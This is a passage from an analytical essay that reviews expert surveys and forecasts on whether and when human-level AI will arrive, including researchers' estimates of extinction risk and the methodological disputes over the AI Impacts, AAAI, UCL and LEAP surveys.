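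For full automation of labor (FAOL), about half of the 774 respondents would have been asked to give the year by which it would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. The averages then imply that roughly two people answered "never" for a 10% chance, three for 50% and four for 90%.

Only 0.5% of respondents answered "never" for a 90% chance of HLMI, compared with 16.5% in Müller and Bostrom's survey. This does not show that disbelief had almost vanished, because Müller and Bostrom offered a box for "never", whereas AI Impacts' respondents had to think of typing a word in a space meant for a number. Grace and colleagues also excluded 568 of the nearly 18,000 answers to the 2023 questions about dates because they were incomplete, and some of those may have come from people who left the space blank because they thought the event would never happen.

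In Adamczewski's figures, at least 15% of the people who were asked for percentages gave FAOL a 0% chance within 50 years, perhaps because they thought it impossible or perhaps because they thought it very distant. For HLMI, at least 85% gave a chance of 10% or more within 40 years, so at most 15% can have been more than 90% sure that it is impossible. The true share is probably much lower, because people who expected HLMI after 2063 could also have given low answers.

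The other half of the HLMI group supports the possibility premise more directly. At least 85% of them named a date within 100 years by which HLMI would have a 90% chance of existing, so they must have been at least 90% sure that it is possible. HLMI is also more than the premise requires, since it has to beat people at every task.

These answers are good evidence that most of the AI researchers who replied believed human-level machines are possible, but they probably overstate how confident the researchers were. Asking for the year when the chance will reach 90% suggests that it will reach 90%. Respondents who gave percentages instead were more cautious, with a median of a 50% chance within 40 years.

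Respondents also disagreed about FAOL more than the averages suggest. In Adamczewski's analysis, the fitted forecasts for 2080 and 2100 form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. Most of the forecasts put FAOL close to certain by 2500, but a substantial minority remain much lower. Some of these respondents may think that machines will never master certain occupations, but they were not asked about this.

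### The chance of a catastrophe

AI Impacts asked almost all respondents how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity in the long run. It told them to assume that "HLMI will at some point exist" and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". It also asked each of them one of three more direct questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without telling them to assume anything about HLMI. The 2023 medians and means are from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

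| Outcome | Assumes HLMI? | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI's long-run impact is extremely bad | Yes | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | No | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | No | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | No | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median respondent gave an extremely bad impact a 5% chance in all three surveys. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance, while 25% gave it no chance. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

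As with Müller and Bostrom's similar question, these answers assume that HLMI will exist, so they are not evidence that respondents think it possible. We would have to multiply the 5% by the probability that HLMI will ever exist to estimate the actual risk from it. Someone who put that probability at 60% would get 3%.

The direct questions let respondents take such doubts into account. The mean direct answer was 16.2%, compared with 9% for the question that assumes HLMI. If only HLMI could cause a catastrophe, and everyone understood the questions in the same way, dividing the first number by the second would give the group's probability of HLMI. The result is 180%, which is impossible for a probability, so respondents must have had somewhat different events in mind. Some may have thought, as Bengio does, that AI could disempower humanity without being better than people at every task. Others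 may have given a lower number when "extremely bad" was one of five outcomes whose probabilities had to add up to 100%.

The answers are also inconsistent because the median probability given for a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI was twice the median for a catastrophe caused by AI advances in general. The first kind of catastrophe is included in the second, so it cannot be more likely. When this inconsistency first appeared in 2022, AI Impacts suggested that it might be due to chance, or that people find a specific story more convincing than a general one. Only about 150 people had answered each question that year. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the general question and 661 answered the one about control. Both medians were the same as in 2022, so chance is now a less likely explanation.

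In 2019, Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 responded. The respondents' median probability that HLMI would have an extremely bad impact was 2%, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' survey. But Zhang and colleagues defined HLMI as machines that could together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They also reworded many other questions, so AI Impacts considers much of their data not directly comparable. Because wording affects the answers so much, the gap between the two medians may not reflect any difference in opinion.

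### How writers use the results

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, the philosopher Toby Ord cites two figures from the 2016 survey: a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 and a median 5% chance of an extremely bad impact. The figures support his point that concern about advanced AI is not confined to outsiders, but they do not show that researchers agree HLMI is possible, because the first comes from curves that all approach 100% and the second is conditional on HLMI existing.

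Articles that report the 2023 survey's dates for human-level performance usually give only the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the preprint and found that seven reported a date. Six gave only the HLMI date (2047), one gave both that and the FAOL date (2116), and none gave only the FAOL date.

Adamczewski recommends combining the two questions. Using medians instead of averages, he gets a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He is more confident that writers should also report how much experts disagree. A reader who sees only one date could easily mistake it for a consensus, but a quarter of the forecasts for 2048 were below 1% and another quarter were above 60%.

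### Criticisms and replies

In January 2024, Scientific American published an article headlined "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks". In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, Grace responded to the main criticisms of the surveys.

Only 15% of the researchers contacted answered. Grace says this is normal for such a large survey. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but suggested that the rate would be about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. Another large survey of AI researchers, from 2025, had a response rate of 4%. But the sample can be biased even if the response rate is normal, so it matters more whether the people who answered differed from those who did not.

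Grace and colleagues compared public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Women and people working in industry were less common among the respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average. Most such characteristics had no clear connection with people's forecasts, but one exception was where they had studied. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. If they had responded at the average rate, the combined date would probably have been slightly earlier.

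Critics also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take part. Grace agrees that AI safety researchers probably are, but thinks there are too few of them to matter. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about them little or very little gave the same median chance of extinction or disempowerment as respondents overall, 5%, so it is hard to attribute that figure to people who were especially worried about AI.

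The paper is less clear about people who had thought a lot about these effects. In one table, 71% of them gave an extremely bad impact more than a 10% chance, but in another, the median for what seems to be the same group is 5%. Both figures cannot be right for the same group, because when most answers are above 10%, the median must be too.

For the possibility premise, the opposite bias would matter more. Researchers who consider HLMI a confused idea might have closed the survey when they saw the term, much as Dreyfus refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey. But even if all 492 people who left the 2023 survey without answering anything did so because they thought HLMI was nonsense, they would make up only 15% of the 3,270 who opened it. The invitation did not mention HLMI, so few people can have ignored it for this reason.

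The surveys have also drawn criticism for their funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which support work on AI risk. Grace says that money for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of it went to paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias. Outsiders cannot verify her motives, but the questions and anonymized answers are public, and Adamczewski reproduced the main results with new code. This rules out most ways of distorting the analysis, but the choice and wording of the questions could still have influenced people's answers.

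Another objection is that people may say 5% when they mean something far smaller. Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. Those who had first seen examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, gave answers nearly a million times lower than the others. Grace replies that a researcher who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%, and that many respondents gave much higher figures. She also doubts that the effect would be as large among people with more mathematical training, though nobody has tried the experiment on AI researchers. The objection weakens the evidence about whether HLMI is possible less, because that evidence comes from people who gave it a 50% or 90% chance.

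Grace accepts that experts' forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable, and that it is unclear how many respondents were thinking of literal extinction. She defends the surveys partly by arguing that people used to say nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk, and that even rough guesses are enough to show this is false. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Grace wrote in the FAQ that the results were coming soon, but they had not appeared on AI Impacts' blog by May 2026.

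## The AAAI survey of 2025 and the expert panels since

*Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025) reported that 76% of the AI researchers surveyed thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). This widely quoted result seems to contradict AI Impacts' forecast of 2047 for human-level AI. The AAAI is the association whose Fellows Etzioni polled in 2016.

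The two results are compatible, because someone can expect AGI by 2047 and also think it will take a method nobody has invented yet. The 76% figure is about whether today's methods will produce AGI, not whether human-level machines are possible.

### What the 76% measures

A panel of 24 researchers prepared the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Etzioni and Russell, who had disagreed about the 2016 poll, were both members, and Bengio contributed to the chapter on AGI. The panel also surveyed the AAAI's wider community and received 475 responses. About a fifth of the respondents were students. Two thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

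Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% (about 260 people) answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% (about 147) answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. The 76% may therefore be a share of far fewer than 475 people, although Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* presents it as the view of "475 AI researchers".

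Scaling up an approach means giving the same kind of system more data and computing power. People who think AGI is impossible should answer that scaling is very unlikely to produce it, but so should people who expect a new idea to produce it within ten years. Like the "never" answers in earlier polls, the 76% is an upper limit on the share of respondents who think AGI is impossible, but it is a much less useful one because it includes everyone who thinks AGI is possible but doubts that scaling will produce it. It may also include people who think scaling could work, since someone who gave it a 30% chance could reasonably answer "unlikely".

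The panel interpreted the answers as suggesting doubt about whether current machine learning is "sufficient" for general intelligence. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* went further and presented the result as a judgment on the field's direction, but an approach that is insufficient by itself can still be part of what eventually works. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrowed the result to language models, and Brookings to systems that predict the next word, although the question covered all current approaches. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* more carefully noted that the answers leave open whether AGI is feasible.

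The answers on reasoning suggest that many respondents thought current systems lacked symbolic AI, meaning programs that apply explicit rules to explicit facts. The panel asked what minimum percentage of symbolic AI a system would need to reach human-level reasoning. Nearly 62% said at least half, and the other 38% said a quarter or less. These respondents were evidently willing to suppose that some mixture of methods would reach that level. However, the two shares add up to 100%, so the results don't account for anyone who thought that no mixture would be enough.

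The chapter on AI with a physical body comes closest to stating the premise that human-level AI is possible. It says that nobody can yet build such an agent with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, but it finds "no intrinsic obstacles" to doing so and suggests that researchers may already have some or most of the building blocks. This is the judgment of a few experts, not a survey result. Still, it appears in the same report as the 76%, so citing the report as a denial of that premise misreads it.

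Respondents' preferences about AGI are weaker evidence of whether they think it is possible. Asked about priorities, 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, but they might have done so because they thought AGI was impossible, because they thought it was dangerous, or because they cared more about useful products. According to The Decoder, 70% opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control such systems, and 82% wanted AGI to be under public control if private companies developed it. Someone who considers AGI a fantasy can still have an opinion about public control, because that question was about what should happen if AGI existed.

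In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) similarly found that only 27% of the experts surveyed agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms could produce AGI. Like the AAAI's respondents, the rest may have expected AGI to come from other methods.

### Is AGI inevitable?

A University College London (UCL) survey by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), *What are AI researchers worried about?*, came closer to asking whether human-level AI is possible. It asked researchers whether they agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable". 51% agreed or strongly agreed, 24% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 25% chose neither.

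The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers as preprints since 2020. The survey ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey, but only 5,318 finished it. The team analyzed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those contacted. Of those 4,260, 77% worked at universities or research organizations, and three quarters said their jobs mostly involved AI.

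Anyone who thinks AGI is inevitable must also think it is possible, so at least 51% of these researchers accepted the possibility premise for whatever they understood by AGI. Those who disagreed that AGI is inevitable may still have accepted the premise, as may those who answered "never" in earlier polls. Van Rooij and her colleagues, for example, accept it but deny that human-level AI is inevitable.

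The share who thought AGI impossible was therefore probably below 24%. It could have been higher only if many of them chose "neither", perhaps because they found the term too confused to agree or disagree with. The 51% is also well below the 75% in Dafoe and Russell's imagined headline about "inevitable" superintelligence, although O'Donovan and colleagues asked about a less extreme kind of machine.

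O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) defined it for readers as a system that does most tasks at least as well as people, but the respondents had not seen that definition. Some may have pictured a conscious machine, and others a chatbot that can discuss any subject. Tech Brew rightly noted that the question included no date and that the survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

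The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's summary of its report *Visions, values, voices* (2025) described "a sense of technological inevitability" in AI research, but only half the respondents shared it.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticize AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and argue that asking for predictions hides uncertainty and disagreement. A single headline date does hide both, but an agree-or-disagree question can hide even more. People who are 70% sure and 99% sure may both tick "agree", and "neither" may mean an even chance or no opinion. AI Impacts at least collected probabilities, which anyone can reanalyze.

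### Believing in AGI and fearing it

The UCL team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, about 3% named existential risk. More people named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). Karanam concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey suggests researchers are not concerned about this threat.

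That conclusion goes too far, because respondents could name only one worry and may have had others. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of human extinction might still name misinformation because it is already happening. Another 4% named alignment and control, and Karanam acknowledges that counting only the 3% leaves out people who worry about controlling future AI. The answers do show that existential risk was rarely these researchers' greatest concern.

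They also show that a belief in AGI hardly commits anyone to a belief in catastrophe. Only 5% of researchers who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable.

O'Donovan and colleagues infer from the respondents' worries that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence. This is doubtful, because half of the same respondents thought AGI was inevitable, and a person can believe that and still worry more about what criminals will do with chatbots this year.

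### The LEAP panel's forecast for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions the same group of computer scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. It also questions members of the public and "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. After the first three waves of questions, the panel included 76 computer scientists, 41 of them professors, and 76 people from industry.

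For its eighth wave, conducted between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how likely panelists thought it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year in which they expected this if it happened at all. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

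The date of 2050 is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree by 2100. The table's last column, which is not in the institute's post, shows the overall probabilities for someone who gave the median expert's answer to every question.

| By | Probability if it happens before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
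| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

This person's probability of AGI would not reach 50% until between 2050 and 2065. Even so, asking separately whether and when AGI will arrive clearly improves on AI Impacts' method, in which every fitted curve eventually approaches 100%.

The remaining 20% covers the possibility that AGI is impossible, but also that it arrives after 2100, is permanently banned, or costs too much, or that the panel cannot agree on whether a system is AGI. A consistent panelist who answered 80% must therefore be at least about 80% sure that AGI is possible, unless they expect the panel to declare it by mistake. But 80% is a median, so up to half of the experts gave a lower figure. The result supports the claim that most of these experts consider AGI probable this century, but not that nearly all of them are sure it is possible.

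The institute's definition leaves out physical work, so it covers less than AI Impacts' "every task". It is more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's in that the machine must outperform about 90% of professionals rather than match a typical person. A footnote in the post gives a different definition, under which AGI arrives once a product on the market outperforms the best human at the great majority of non-physical work tasks. That standard is harder to meet than the 90th percentile, so a reader who relies on the footnote will take the forecast to be about a more capable machine.

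The panel's forecasts of near-term progress soon looked cautious. One forecast was for the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, as measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was more than four fifths of the expected increase. Faster progress than expected is a reason to distrust the panel's dates, but not to doubt that human-level AI is possible.

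LEAP can also show whether individuals change their minds, which AI Impacts' surveys could not. The institute asked panelists in 2025 and again in 2026 how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among the experts who answered both times, the share who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% in the first wave to 53% in the eighth. The institute would have to ask them the AGI question again to learn whether their belief in AGI has also changed.

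### The dispute over three scenarios

Criticism of an earlier LEAP question helps in interpreting the newer one. In the first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes could make coffee and load a dishwasher.

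Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that people who expected much less progress than the slow scenario described had no scenario to choose, and that calling such large advances "slow" might have led panelists to raise their forecasts. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that the slow scenario was the best match for anything slower, and that the institute had told panelists to pick the closest description even if it did not fit exactly. Some panelists had thought the slow scenario was already true.

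Murphy's reply explains how to answer the question, but it does not rule out the effect on forecasts that Bouchard suspected. Testing for that effect would require giving another group a different set of scenarios. Murphy said that LEAP includes experiments on wording and that the institute would publish more of them.

Bouchard's other objection was that the institute had reported shares of votes as probabilities. It had announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the experts had been predicting what share of panelists would choose that scenario. The two numbers can differ widely. For example, a panelist who is 60% sure that progress will be rapid, and thinks everyone will recognize it if it is, might give 100% as their best single guess for the share of votes. In December 2025, the institute corrected the report to describe the 23% as the average expert's prediction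 of that share.

The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids this problem because respondents gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree. The arrival of AGI still depends on a future vote, which gives the question a definite answer. But two people with the same expectations about machines could give different probabilities if one expects the panel to be harder to convince.

### Twenty-five researchers on AI that improves itself

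Interviews can show what people mean by their answers, which surveys rarely do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Eleven of the interviewees worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. The interviews were about recursive improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then develop still better ones.

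Field and colleagues write in their abstract that the 25 participating researchers agreed recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it would happen. Their counts differ in the body of the paper, where they write in one place that all but one participant acknowledged the possibility and in another that two clearly dismissed it. By either count, at least 23 did not reject it. Sixteen raised technical doubts about explosive growth, citing constraints such as shortages of computing power or data, which would limit how fast AI could improve itself but not make improvement impossible.

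People at the leading companies mostly thought there was a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. This is much the same disagreement about methods as in the AAAI survey. Many participants on both sides expected it to be harder for AI to choose which ideas were worth testing than to carry out the experiments.

A machine capable of recursive improvement might still lack human-level intelligence, because it could be excellent at AI research and poor at raising a child or negotiating a treaty. But AI research is difficult intellectual work, so anyone who thinks machines could take it over accepts an important part of the possibility premise. That part is especially relevant to the risk arguments, because a machine that could do AI research might help build others with the abilities it lacked.

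The interviews cannot show how common these views are, and Field and colleagues explicitly make no claim about a consensus. They looked for people who had written about self-improving AI or presented work at related workshops, then asked them to suggest others. They tried to include critics, but researchers who never think about the subject had little chance of being invited. Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, whereas 3% of the UCL respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in who was asked and what they were asked.

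Some participants thought that social pressure shaped what researchers would say. One PhD student said that academics who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". At the leading companies, managers encouraged such discussions. But participants noted that strong believers were more likely to take jobs there, and skeptics thought the companies had a financial reason to exaggerate. These pressures could distort expert opinion in either direction.

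A professor from China unintentionally showed how easily people confuse whether something is possible with when it will happen. The professor described reactions in China to the idea of an intelligence explosion by saying that "people don't think it's possible", and then that "they think it's years ahead". A survey that recorded only the first remark would have counted these people as believing an intelligence explosion is impossible.

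In July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement on the pace of AI development. This is also testimony from insiders, who may know things that outsiders do not. But people who disagree with a statement don't sign it, so the signatures cannot show what share of employees agree with it, let alone what AI researchers in general think is possible.

### Whether human-level machines already exist

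In a 2026 comment in Nature, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued that AI has already reached human-level intelligence. If they are right, the possibility premise is true and needs no survey to support it. The dispute is then more about what human-level intelligence requires than about whether it depends on biology.

The LEAP experts were evidently using a stricter standard. A few months after the comment appeared, the median expert expected most of the panel to recognize AGI only around 2050, if at all before 2100. They may still have agreed with Chen and colleagues about what existing systems could do. The institute's test requires doing better than about nine tenths of professionals in every non-physical occupation, which no human could do. A person who knows about as much as a good student in every subject would fail it but still seem generally intelligent.

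It therefore seems reasonable to call a machine generally intelligent even if some people can do things it cannot. For the risk arguments, though, it is more useful to ask which kinds of work machines can complete. A machine that writes well on every subject but cannot finish a long project without help might count as intelligent, but it would be in a poor position to take power from anyone.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures this for freelance work. It gives AI agents projects that clients had paid people to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. At the time, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

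The index shows machines matching professionals on 41.3% of a varied set of paid projects, only thirteen months after they could do almost none of them. They still fell short on most projects, so the index does not show that AI has reached human level even in freelance work. It also does not show that AI can do 41.3% of jobs, since most jobs involve more than a series of separate projects, and many involve physical work. Someone who still thinks that human-level performance requires biology now has to explain why biology is needed for the remaining projects but not for those machines can already do.

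It is less clear what this progress means for the 76% of AAAI respondents who doubted that scaling would be enough. If Claude Fable 5.2 is essentially a larger version of the systems they had in mind, their doubts look weaker than they did in March 2025. If it depends on important new methods, they may have been right about scaling, and AGI could still arrive much sooner than many of them expected. The survey did not define "current AI approaches", so even the arrival of AGI might not settle whether they were wrong.
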